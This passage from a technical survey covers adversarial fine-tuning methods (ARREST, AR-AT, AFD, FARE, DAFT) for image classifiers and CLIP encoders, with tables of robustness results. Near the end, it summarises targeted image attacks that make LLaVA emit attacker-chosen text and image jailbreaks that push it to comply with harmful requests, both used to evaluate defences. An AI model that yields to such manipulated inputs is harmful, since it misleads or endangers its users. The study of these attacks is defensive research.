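| Training | WideResNet-34-10 clean | AutoAttack | Share recovered | ResNet-18 clean | AutoAttack | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.37% | 0% | – | 94.53% | 0% | – |
| Plain adversarial | 87.14% | 44.04% | – | 84.71% | 44.19% | – |
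| Fine-tuning alone | 87.54% | 48.74% | 5% | 84.08% | 45.36% | −6% |
| With latent loss | 88.52% | 50.20% | 17% | 85.11% | 46.01% | 4% |
| With noisy replay | 88.94% | 48.63% | 22% | 85.52% | 45.29% | 8% |
| ARREST (both) | 90.24% | 50.20% | 38% | 86.63% | 46.14% | 20% |

Starting from clean weights barely improves clean accuracy by itself. On the larger network, the latent loss then adds 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.5 points of robustness. Noisy replay adds another 1.7 points of clean accuracy and leaves robustness unchanged. The pattern is the same on the smaller network, but the share recovered is only half as large.

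On the WideResNet, fine-tuning alone is 4.7 points more robust than the baseline, a published model from the RobustBench leaderboard, but much of that gap comes from the choice of baseline. When Zhou and colleagues trained both versions in the same setup, fine-tuning was only 2.7 points more robust than adversarial training from scratch (48.49% against 45.81%).

On CIFAR-100, ARREST reaches 73.05% clean accuracy and 24.32% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.59% and 22.86% for plain adversarial training. Suzuki and colleagues do not report a standard-trained model's accuracy on this dataset. If the 78.76% that Cui and colleagues measured for the same architecture is a fair substitute, ARREST recovers 70% of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, nearly twice the share it recovers on CIFAR-10.

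Suzuki and colleagues attribute these gains to preserved representations. As evidence, they report the average cosine similarity between each network's latent vectors and the clean model's on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Cosine similarity to the clean model |
|---|---|
| Plain adversarial, from scratch | 0.255 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.753 |
| With noisy replay | 0.764 |
| With latent loss | 0.894 |
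| ARREST | 0.901 |

The value for training from scratch overstates the damage, because two networks that start from different random weights can learn equally good features in a different order, and their vectors will then point in different directions. Fine-tuning alone, at 0.753, is a fairer baseline.

From there, similarity and clean accuracy do not rise in proportion. The latent loss raises similarity by 0.141 and clean accuracy by 1.0 point, while noisy replay raises similarity by only 0.011 but clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Replay therefore seems to help mainly through something other than similarity, perhaps because the student trains on more non-adversarial images.

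Even ARREST's similarity of 0.901 leaves a substantial mismatch. The distance is about 0.1, which gives a loss of about 5 when multiplied by the weight of 50. By comparison, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3. Despite the heavy penalty, the student evidently cannot both reproduce the clean model's vectors and resist attacks.

### Why replaying clean images fails

When Suzuki and colleagues replayed clean images, the student kept its high clean accuracy but did not become more robust over the seven epochs they plotted. Its robustness rose when they replayed noisy images instead.

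Suzuki and colleagues explain the failure by a mismatch between the distributions of clean and attacked images. Training on both at once makes optimisation difficult, and the student learns suitable representations of only the clean images. Random noise does not fool the clean model, but it moves the representations slightly towards those of attacked images. They show this in a two-dimensional map of the clean model's vectors for 100 dog pictures, where the noisy versions lie close to the clean ones but slightly towards the attacked ones.

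The loss function suggests a further reason. The undefended model already classifies almost all its clean training images correctly, and its latent distance to itself is zero. Its weights therefore nearly minimise the loss on any clean image, so replaying one pulls the student back towards a model with no robustness. On a noisy image, the undefended model's latent vector differs slightly from the clean target, so the student still has to learn some stability.

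Batch normalisation may add to the problem. These layers rescale each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch, and statistics from a mixture of clean and attacked images suit neither kind well. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, trained a ResNet-18 with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images and shared all other weights. With the layers for attacked images, its accuracy was 87.93% on clean images and 52.13% under 20-step PGD. With the layers for clean images, its accuracy was 92.84% and 1.98%. Changing only the normalisation layers thus removed nearly all of the network's robustness. Whether this happens under clean replay remains untested.

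### Latent vectors, logits and attention maps

Suzuki and colleagues also replaced the latent target with two alternatives. One was the teacher's logits, as in BGAT. The other was an attention map, which shows how strongly the network responds at each position in the image. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *AGKD-BML*, had used such maps from a frozen clean teacher, together with a second loss that shapes distances between images in feature space. To compute the map, the method adds up the absolute values of all C feature channels at each position and scales the result to length 1:

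$$\mathrm{map}(h) = \frac{F(h)}{\|F(h)\|_2}, \qquad F(h) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} |h_c|.$$

All three versions start from the clean weights, keep the label loss and omit noisy replay.

| Target during fine-tuning | Weight | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| Logits | 1 | 87.45% | 49.62% |
| Attention map | 2 | 87.70% | 49.05% |
| Latent vector | 50 | 88.52% | 50.20% |

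The latent target performs best on both measures. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the other two targets constrain the student only weakly, because the attention map does not show which features were active and matching the logits affects the representation only indirectly.

The loss weights could explain this more simply. Suzuki and colleagues took the logit weight of 1 from Cui and colleagues, who used it with squared error, which has no upper limit. The comparison appears to keep ARREST's angular distance, which never exceeds 1. If so, the logit term could add at most 1 to the loss, while the latent term could add up to 50. The label loss is a further handicap, since it lowered robustness by two points in LBGAT. The table shows that ARREST's latent loss works better than a weak logit loss, but it is little evidence about BGAT's squared error without a label loss.

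### More robust competitors

ARREST has the highest clean accuracy among the leading methods in Suzuki and colleagues' comparison, but the lowest robustness. In the table below, LBGAT is the logit method with a trained guide, AWP perturbs the weights during training, LAS-AT learns how to choose its training attacks, and S²O regularises statistics of the weights. All results are for WideResNet-34-10.

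| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARREST | 90.24% | 50.20% | 73.05% | 24.32% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.18% | 70.25% | 26.73% |
| LAS-AT | 86.23% | 53.58% | 61.80% | 29.03% |
| S²O | 85.67% | 54.10% | 63.40% | 27.60% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 54.04% | 60.38% | 28.86% |

On CIFAR-10, ARREST has 2.02 points more clean accuracy than LBGAT but 1.98 points less robustness. The 38% share recovered overstates ARREST's progress because it is measured against plain adversarial training, which is a weak baseline for robustness. In this form, ARREST does not reach 54% accuracy under AutoAttack.

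To compare methods that balance clean accuracy and robustness differently, Suzuki and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of ARREST and 22 earlier CIFAR-10 models, then measured how far each method lies above or below it. ARREST lies 3.5 points above the curve and LBGAT 2.7. By this measure, ARREST both moves along the trade-off and improves it, though the margin depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Suzuki and colleagues also combined ARREST with AWP, which made it more robust but slightly lowered its clean accuracy.

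### Using the student as its own reference

Waseda and colleagues obtained similar results without a frozen model. Their method, AR-AT, trains one network from scratch and uses its own vector for the clean image as the target for its vector for the attacked image. TRADES similarly matches predictions on the two images but loses clean accuracy, so the difficulty is avoiding the same loss.

They trace part of that loss to the distance term, which can move both vectors. It draws the attacked vector z′ towards the clean vector z, but it also draws z towards z′, which the attack has corrupted. In a plain version of this loss function, the gradient of the distance term opposed the gradient of the classification loss for more than 40% of the network's parameters. AR-AT therefore treats z as a constant when it computes the gradient. A frozen teacher has the same effect because training doesn't change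 its vectors.

The second remedy is the separate normalisation layers described above. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the plain version scored 82.93% on clean images and 46.50% under AutoAttack. Holding z constant alone lowered both scores slightly, while separate normalisation alone raised them to 84.35% and 47.96%. Using both gave 85.51% and 49.30%.

Waseda and colleagues propose that distillation from a clean teacher works because the second network provides both remedies. The versions of their loss that lacked these remedies became more robust when they used separate networks for clean and attacked images, as expected if this explanation is right. They also added both remedies to TRADES, which then scored 85.62% and 48.58%, close to LBGAT's 85.50% and 49.26% in the same setup.

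That modified TRADES matches outputs, whereas the 85.51% and 49.30% above come from matching latent vectors. The two have nearly the same clean accuracy, so the advantage of latent targets looks smaller here than in Suzuki and colleagues' comparison. AR-AT does better only with further additions, including a small predictor network that maps the attacked vector to the clean one and makes training more stable, and a loss that covers several late layers instead of one.

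The complete method matches or slightly exceeds ARREST on CIFAR-10. The ARREST figures are the ones Suzuki and colleagues reported, because they released no code.

| Method, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARREST | 90.24% | 50.20% | 73.05% | 24.32% |
| AR-AT | 90.89% | 50.77% | 72.51% | 24.18% |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 90.06% | 54.03% | 72.37% | 27.31% |

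Weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with their average over training, accounts for the large gain in robustness in the last row. ARREST might benefit from it too. In a separate test without averaging, Waseda and colleagues trained AR-AT with a budget of 9/255 instead of 8/255. AR-AT then beat LBGAT on CIFAR-10 in both clean accuracy (89.83% against 88.28%) and accuracy under AutoAttack (52.60% against 52.49%).

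The clean model's particular features are therefore not needed to reach this level of accuracy. A frozen model provides a ready-made target and shortens adversarial training, which takes 20 epochs in ARREST and 100 in AR-AT.

### Adversarial Fine-tuning via Disentanglement

A student can resemble the clean teacher and still respond differently to the clean and attacked versions of an image. ARREST never compares the student's vectors for the two versions. Zhou and colleagues measured the gap between these vectors as the largest difference in any single feature. The gap grew during fine-tuning with or without the latent loss, ending at 0.236 for fine-tuning alone and 0.453 for ARREST. Part of ARREST's larger gap could reflect longer vectors, because its angular loss does not limit their length.

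Their method, Adversarial Fine-tuning via Disentanglement (AFD), tries to remove the part of the latent vector that the attack has corrupted. It places two linear maps, D₁ and D₂, between the feature extractor and the last layer W. Each map turns the attacked image's vector into another vector of the same size:

$$f_1 = D_1 h_\theta(x+\delta), \qquad f_2 = D_2 h_\theta(x+\delta).$$

The first vector, f₁, is meant to keep the useful features, and f₂ to collect the misleading ones. For each batch, AFD makes three updates in turn:

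1. It trains D₂ alone so that W classifies f₂ as the most probable wrong class y′. For an attacked dog that the student almost labels "cat", f₂ should come to represent whatever suggests a cat. The loss is L₁ = L_CE(W f₂, y′).
2. It pushes f₁ away from f₂ while treating f₂ as a constant, with the loss L₂ = −d(f₁, f₂).
3. It trains f₁ to give the correct label and to match the frozen model's vector for the clean image, with the loss L₃ = L_CE(W f₁, y) + 25 d(f₁, h_θ₀(x)).

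The total loss is 0.05 L₁ + 0.25 L₂ + L₃, and the third term is essentially ARREST's latent loss at half the weight. After training, the developer discards D₂ and multiplies W by D₁ to get a single matrix. The deployed network has the same size and structure as the original, so any benefit must come from how the extra losses shape the weights.

Zhou and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods on three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 images. Each cell below gives WideResNet-34-10's clean accuracy, followed by its accuracy under AutoAttack.

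| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 86.35% / 45.81% | 60.30% / 22.65% | 54.24% / 16.51% |
| TRADES | 85.68% / 49.22% | 57.67% / 25.25% | 49.22% / 18.51% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 87.42% / 48.49% | 64.92% / 23.59% | 57.17% / 18.02% |
| With latent loss | 88.54% / 49.57% | 68.50% / 25.28% | 60.92% / 19.01% |
| ARREST | 88.42% / 49.45% | 69.52% / 24.55% | 65.07% / 16.67% |
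| AFD | 88.08% / 51.62% | 68.51% / 27.62% | 63.89% / 19.13% |

The latent loss replicates well. It improves both clean accuracy and robustness on all three datasets, and its CIFAR-10 scores are almost the same as Suzuki and colleagues'. Noisy replay replicates less well. On CIFAR-10 it adds nothing, whereas Suzuki and colleagues reported a gain of 1.7 points. On the other two datasets it raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy rises by 4.2 points and robustness falls by 2.3.

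With 95.37% as the standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share that ARREST recovers falls from 38% in the original paper to 23% here. On CIFAR-100, it falls from 70% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues used one-tenth of the original learning rate and averaged the weights during training, and either change could have affected the result. The cause is hard to determine because there is no official code to compare against.

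AFD adds two points of robustness to the latent loss on CIFAR-10 but lowers clean accuracy by half a point. On CIFAR-100, it adds 2.3 points of robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Its share recovered is 19% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on CIFAR-100. The gains are smaller on a ResNet-18. There, TRADES remains more robust than AFD on both CIFAR datasets, though its clean accuracy is much lower.

An ablation on the ResNet-18 shows that the gains from the two halves of AFD overlap. Fine-tuning alone scored 83.93% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.48% under AutoAttack. Adding only the two linear maps and their losses gave 84.63% and 46.88%, and adding only the match to the frozen model gave 84.61% and 46.81%. Adding both gave 84.88% and 47.40%, a smaller improvement than the sum of the separate gains. Most of the improvement on this network is therefore possible without using the frozen model's vectors.

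It is also doubtful that f₂ isolates the misleading features. Although its loss rewards wrong answers, on CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet it still classifies 62.84% of clean images correctly, compared with 68.51% for f₁. The separation is much clearer on CIFAR-10, where f₂ classifies 46.89% correctly and f₁ 88.08%. Yet AFD improves robustness at least as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, so how well the features are separated does not explain the size of the gain.

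### Clean and robust teachers together

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi et al., 2026) uses different teachers for clean and attacked images. In the base method, the student learns from a robust teacher's outputs and inner-layer features. Double distillation adds a clean teacher that supplies target probabilities for clean images. In joint distillation, the clean teacher supplies inner-layer features as well. Unlike in ARREST and AFD, the clean teacher never guides the student's response to attacked images.

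| Student: ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher only | 83.25% | 51.81% |
| Clean teacher's probabilities added | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Clean teacher's features added too | 84.02% | 51.89% |

The clean teacher raises clean accuracy by 0.8 points and barely changes robustness. The gain comes from its probabilities, since adding its features makes almost no difference. In a second setup with different regularisation and a longer training attack, the variants with and without feature matching again scored within 0.01 points of each other on both measures. Takahashi and colleagues also varied the size of the student. With students smaller than a quarter of the teacher's size, both two-teacher variants lost robustness faster than the version with only a robust teacher.

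## Matching the image embeddings of the original CLIP

CLIP's users choose their own classes, or pass the image encoder's output to a language model that describes the picture. A robust encoder therefore has to keep working on tasks that its fine-tuning didn't cover. TeCoA, an early defence for CLIP, fine-tuned the encoder with class labels, and the encoder lost much of its ability to do so. Its best-known successor, FARE, uses no labels and instead trains the encoder to match the embeddings of a frozen copy of CLIP.

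### TeCoA and its two faults

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It is plain adversarial training applied to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The text encoder stays frozen and supplies one embedding for each ImageNet class. Training updates only the image encoder:

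$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\right].$$

Here p is CLIP's zero-shot probability. Across ImageNet and 15 other datasets, the method raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack by more than 31 points.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) identifies two faults in TeCoA's loss. First, the loss depends only on an image's similarities to the ImageNet class names. Suppose the text embeddings of "dog" and "truck" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a picture of a beagle has the image embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8). If fine-tuning changes the image embedding to (0.6, 0, −0.8), its similarities to "dog" and "truck" are still 0.6 and 0, so the loss doesn't change. But if a user later classifies the picture by breed, and the text embeddings of "beagle" and "poodle" are (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), CLIP now labels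 the picture "poodle".

The training attacks can be just as narrow. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked pictures from six animal classes using the usual sentence, "A photo of a {label}". Every attack lowered the picture's similarity to that sentence, but only 64.8% lowered its similarity to fuller descriptions written by a language model. Their method, SAFT, trains on attacks that lower a picture's average similarity to many descriptions. It improves zero-shot robust accuracy by at least 3.85 points on average over earlier methods, but it still needs labels.

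The second fault is that TeCoA doesn't constrain the embedding's length, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. Tripling the beagle's embedding to (1.8, 0, 2.4) changes none of its cosine similarities. A language model that uses CLIP's unscaled output could therefore receive inputs unlike any it was trained on.

### How FARE works

Schlarmann and colleagues' alternative is FARE, short for Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings. With v for the image embedding and θ₀ for the frozen weights, it solves

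$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|v_\theta(x+\delta) - v_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

This is the general objective without a label loss, with the embedding as the layer and squared Euclidean distance as the distance. Both changes to the beagle's embedding now produce a loss, 2.56 for reversing the sign of the third coordinate and 4 for tripling the length.

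Training runs as follows:

1. Make two copies of CLIP's image encoder and freeze one.
2. Draw a batch of 128 images, without labels, and compute the frozen encoder's embeddings of the clean versions.
3. Take ten PGD steps of size 1/255 to move the student's embedding of each image as far as possible from its target.
4. Update the student to reduce that distance.

Fine-tuning needs only two passes through ImageNet, which take about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. Any collection of images would work, but Schlarmann and colleagues chose ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

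The choice of distance function matters little. With ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences changed average zero-shot accuracy by at most 0.2 points, with or without an attack. The learning rate mattered more. Raising it tenfold lowered clean zero-shot accuracy from 48.6% to 44.4% and raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 21.9% to 23.8%. FARE uses the lower rate to protect clean accuracy, so some of the clean accuracy it preserves comes from limiting how far the weights move.

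### What one loss value guarantees

FARE's attack maximises the same distance that training minimises. The argument that the clean image lies inside the attacker's box, which is only approximate for BGAT, is therefore strict here. For one image, let r be the largest distance from the frozen clean embedding to the student's embedding of any image in the box, so that the loss is r². Two limits follow:

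- The student's clean embedding lies within r of the original one.
- The embeddings of any two images z and z′ in the box each lie within r of the same target, so they lie within 2r of each other:

$$\|v_\theta(z) - v_\theta(z')\|_2 \le \|v_\theta(z) - v_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2 + \|v_{\theta_0}(x) - v_\theta(z')\|_2 \le 2r.$$

PGD can miss the point with the largest loss, so a measured loss gives only a lower estimate of r². Schlarmann and colleagues measured the average squared distances for ViT-L/14 encoders on 500 ImageNet images, using a 100-step attack at 4/255. ViT-L/14 is the larger version of CLIP used in their main experiments.

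| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

For an image with the average loss of FARE trained at 4/255, r is √81.9, or about 9.0. Fine-tuning can therefore have moved the clean embedding by at most 9.0, and the embeddings of two attacked versions of the image can be at most 18.1 apart. The measured clean shift is about 6.9. By comparison, an attack moves the original CLIP's embedding by about 30. TeCoA's embeddings are far from the original ones even without an attack, as expected, because its loss doesn't include the original embeddings.

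A short distance also limits the change in image-text similarity. For any text embedding t, Schlarmann and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\cos(v_\theta(x), t) - \cos(v_{\theta_0}(x), t)\right| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|v_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|v_\theta(x)\|_2}\right)\left\|v_\theta(x) - v_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|_2.$$

The proof first scales both image embeddings to length 1. Their similarities to a text embedding of length 1 differ by at most the distance between the scaled image embeddings. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most twice the original distance divided by the length of either embedding. The same steps work for an attacked image, with x + δ in place of x in the student's embedding.

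If the original embedding has length 20 and the student's is no longer, a shift of 6.9 can change the similarity by at most 2 × 6.9/20, or 0.69. In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) write the same limit as 2√ρ, where ρ is the squared shift divided by the squared length of the original embedding, here 0.12.

This limit is very loose, partly because of the factor of 2. A vector that ends 6.9 away from one of length 20 can have turned by at most 20°, and two vectors of length 1 at that angle are only 0.35 apart. A change of 0.35 also requires a text embedding that points exactly along the shift. Along a random direction in the 768 dimensions of ViT-L/14's embeddings, the typical change would be about 0.013. But attackers do not choose directions at random, so this smaller figure does not limit the change they can cause.

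The theorem cannot guarantee that labels stay the same at these distances. If CLIP's scale s is 100, a lead of 0.02 in similarity makes one class about seven times as probable as another. That lead is sure to survive only if each similarity changes by less than 0.01, which requires an embedding of length 20 to shift by less than 0.1. The measured shift is about 70 times as large. The theorem still shows that as the loss approaches zero, the student's similarities to every possible text, including texts not used in training, approach those of the original CLIP.

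*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports measurements that lead to a similar conclusion without an assumed length. With embeddings scaled to length 1, the average squared distance between FARE and the original CLIP on clean images was 0.161. This is a distance of about 0.40, so some similarities could change by that much. FARE still keeps most of its clean accuracy, so much of the shift is evidently in directions that don't change the ranking of classes.

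### Zero-shot accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues tested both methods on 13 datasets that neither had used in training. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD. The share recovered below uses TeCoA, at the same training budget, as the adversarial baseline.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
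| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | – |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 53% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | – |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 37% |

FARE recovers about half of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses at the smaller training budget, and over a third at the larger one. The remaining losses vary across datasets. On EuroSAT's satellite images, clean accuracy falls from 62.6% to 25.4% even at the smaller budget.

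When trained at 2/255, FARE loses some robustness in exchange for part of its gain in clean accuracy. It is slightly less robust than TeCoA under an attack at 2/255 and 6.5 points less robust under one at 4/255. FARE still improves the trade-off on unfamiliar datasets, and the strongest evidence is the comparison between its 4/255 version and TeCoA's 2/255 version. Their clean accuracies are close, at 61.1% and 60.0%, but FARE is 2.3 points more robust under attacks at 2/255 and 5.4 points more robust at 4/255.

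With ViT-B/32, FARE was also less robust than TeCoA to perturbations larger than the training budget. After training at 1/255, clean zero-shot accuracy was 60.5% for FARE and 53.1% for TeCoA, against 64.1% for the original CLIP, so FARE avoided 67% of TeCoA's loss in clean accuracy. The two were equally robust at 1/255. Robust accuracy at 2/255 was 20.1% for FARE and 26.6% for TeCoA, and at 4/255 it was 2.9% and 9.6%.

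The losses may explain why TeCoA holds up better than FARE when the attack is stronger than expected. FARE's loss reaches zero once the student reproduces the original embedding, even if the original CLIP chose the right class by a narrow margin. TeCoA's cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin widens, and a wider margin takes a stronger attack to overcome.

TeCoA has an advantage on ImageNet because it trains with labels. Trained at 2/255, it reaches 80.2% clean accuracy, above the original CLIP's 74.9%, and 62.3% under attack at the same budget. FARE reaches 74.2% clean and 46.1% under attack. TeCoA gains clean accuracy on ImageNet but loses 13 points elsewhere, as one would expect if its training fits it to one set of class names.

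### Replacing the encoder in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are vision-language models that connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Because FARE keeps the embeddings close to the originals, a developer can replace CLIP's encoder with the robust one without changing anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B.

The table averages scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The captioning score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100, so the averages are not percentages. The attack runs Auto-PGD repeatedly against several correct answers, each time continuing only with the images on which it has not yet succeeded.

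| Model and encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | – |
| LLaVA, TeCoA at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | – |
| LLaVA, FARE at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 65% |
| LLaVA, TeCoA at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | – |
| LLaVA, FARE at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47% |
| OpenFlamingo, original CLIP | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | – |
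| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA at 2/255 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 | – |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE at 2/255 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 | 76% |
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA at 4/255 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 | – |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE at 4/255 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 | 50% |

FARE recovers a larger share here than in zero-shot classification and is more robust than TeCoA in every comparison but one. The exception is OpenFlamingo attacked at 4/255, which is again a stronger attack than the training budget. With LLaVA-1.5 13B, which Schlarmann and colleagues tested only on clean images, FARE trained at 2/255 recovers 64%, almost the same share as with the 7B model.

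The guarantee does not directly explain these results, because FARE applies its loss only to the class token, the vector that summarises the whole image. LLaVA uses the second-to-last layer's vectors for all tokens, including those for individual image patches, which the loss does not constrain. Training on all tokens brought no improvement, so protecting the class token apparently protects the patch vectors well enough in practice.

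Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact text chosen by the attacker, such as one beginning "Sell your stocks". They used six target texts with 25 images each and ran Auto-PGD for 10,000 steps. With the original CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded at both 2/255 and 4/255. No attempt succeeded against any of the robust encoders at 2/255. At 4/255, the attack succeeded 5 times against TeCoA trained at 2/255, 3 times against FARE trained at 2/255, and never against either encoder trained at 4/255.

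With only 500 steps, the attack at 2/255 succeeded in 59.3% of attempts on the original CLIP, so a shorter test would have made even an undefended model look partly robust. No successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Forcing an exact sentence is also much harder than making a caption wrong, and FARE's average score in LLaVA still falls from 65.0 to 26.3 under the untargeted attack at 4/255. FARE and TeCoA resist the targeted attack about equally well, but FARE's captions are more accurate. For one clean street scene, the caption with FARE was "A busy street with many people and cars", while the caption with TeCoA described a crowd in a parking lot.

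Matching embeddings has no clear advantage over TeCoA against jailbreaks, where the attacker uses an image to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With perturbations of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests when using the original encoder, 15 with FARE and 14 with TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overstate robustness.

On at least one task, adversarial fine-tuning raises clean accuracy instead of lowering it. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) used encoders to choose which of two pictures looks more like a third and compared the choices with human judgements. On the NIGHTS dataset, FARE raised the clean accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 85.1% to 91.1%. TeCoA reached 91.0%, so the improvement seems to come from adversarial fine-tuning in general rather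 than from the frozen targets. FARE also slightly improved DINO, to which TeCoA cannot be applied directly because DINO has no text encoder.

### Adding captions with Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, keep FARE's distance and add a loss based on captions. Captions describe more of a picture than a class name does. With t⁺ for the embedding of the image's own caption and t⁻ for the most similar wrong caption in the batch, the loss of Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning (DAFT) is

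$$\max\left(\cos(v_\theta(x+\delta), t^-) - \cos(v_\theta(x+\delta), t^+) + 0.2,\ 0\right) + 0.5\left\|v_\theta(x+\delta) - v_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

The first term falls to zero once the correct caption's similarity exceeds the closest wrong caption's by 0.2. If the two similarities are 0.25 and 0.22, the term is 0.17. The attack maximises the whole loss, so it is designed both to move the embedding and to reduce the correct caption's lead.

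DAFT, FARE and TeCoA were trained on COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, at a budget of 4/255. The classification results are averages over 11 datasets, and the LLaVA results are average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | LLaVA captions, clean | LLaVA captions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 102.4 | 3.1 |
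| TeCoA | 40.4% | 26.9% | 16.5% | 64.7 | 20.9 |
| FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% | 82.7 | 30.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% | 80.8 | 32.7 |

DAFT is slightly more robust than FARE and slightly less accurate on clean images. It recovers 47% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, compared with 50% for FARE. On question answering with LLaVA, it scores 0.9 points higher than FARE under attack at 4/255 and 0.6 points lower on clean images. Captions therefore improve robustness slightly but do not recover more clean accuracy.

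The difference may be small because the two terms have different scales. The caption term can never exceed 2.2, while FARE's squared distance averaged 81.9 in Schlarmann and colleagues' test. If DAFT also uses unscaled embeddings, as its formula implies, the FARE term probably dominates.

The ablation supports this reading. Under attack at 2/255, zero-shot accuracy is 37.7% with FARE's term alone, 33.7% with the caption term alone, and 38.9% with both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report 26.5% for FARE's term combined with class labels instead of captions. However, their results for this combination are identical on all three tasks to those they report for PMG-AFT, a separate method that uses the original CLIP's predictions, so they may not reliably show how labels compare with captions.

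The change of training data reveals more about TeCoA than about DAFT. When trained on ImageNet, TeCoA at 4/255 lost 18.9 points of clean zero-shot accuracy and FARE lost 12.0. When trained on COCO, they lost 36.0 and 18.1. The test datasets differ somewhat, but the drop nearly doubled for TeCoA and grew by half for FARE. COCO has far fewer object classes than ImageNet, which should hurt TeCoA more because its training loss uses class names and FARE's does not.

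Two other methods combine captions with embedding matching:

- QT-AFT, from Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, uses detailed captions in place of class labels. In Cui, Guan and Zhang's comparison on ViT-B/32, it scored 56.07% on clean images and 29.86% under attack, against 57.09% and 29.34% for FARE.
- AdvFLYP, from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), repeats CLIP's original contrastive training on attacked web images. Those attacks distort the embeddings, and a penalty for drifting away from the original ones markedly improved clean accuracy. When Cui, Guan and Zhang trained both methods on captioned images, AdvFLYP still scored below FARE on clean images (57.00% against 59.37%) and under attack (28.98% against 30.14%).

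### Penalising some directions more than others

FARE penalises a shift of a given length equally in every direction, but some directions matter more for classification. Suppose two class names have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A shift of (0.07, −0.07) changes the first class's lead over the second by 0.14. A shift of (0.07, 0.07) has the same FARE loss but leaves the lead unchanged.

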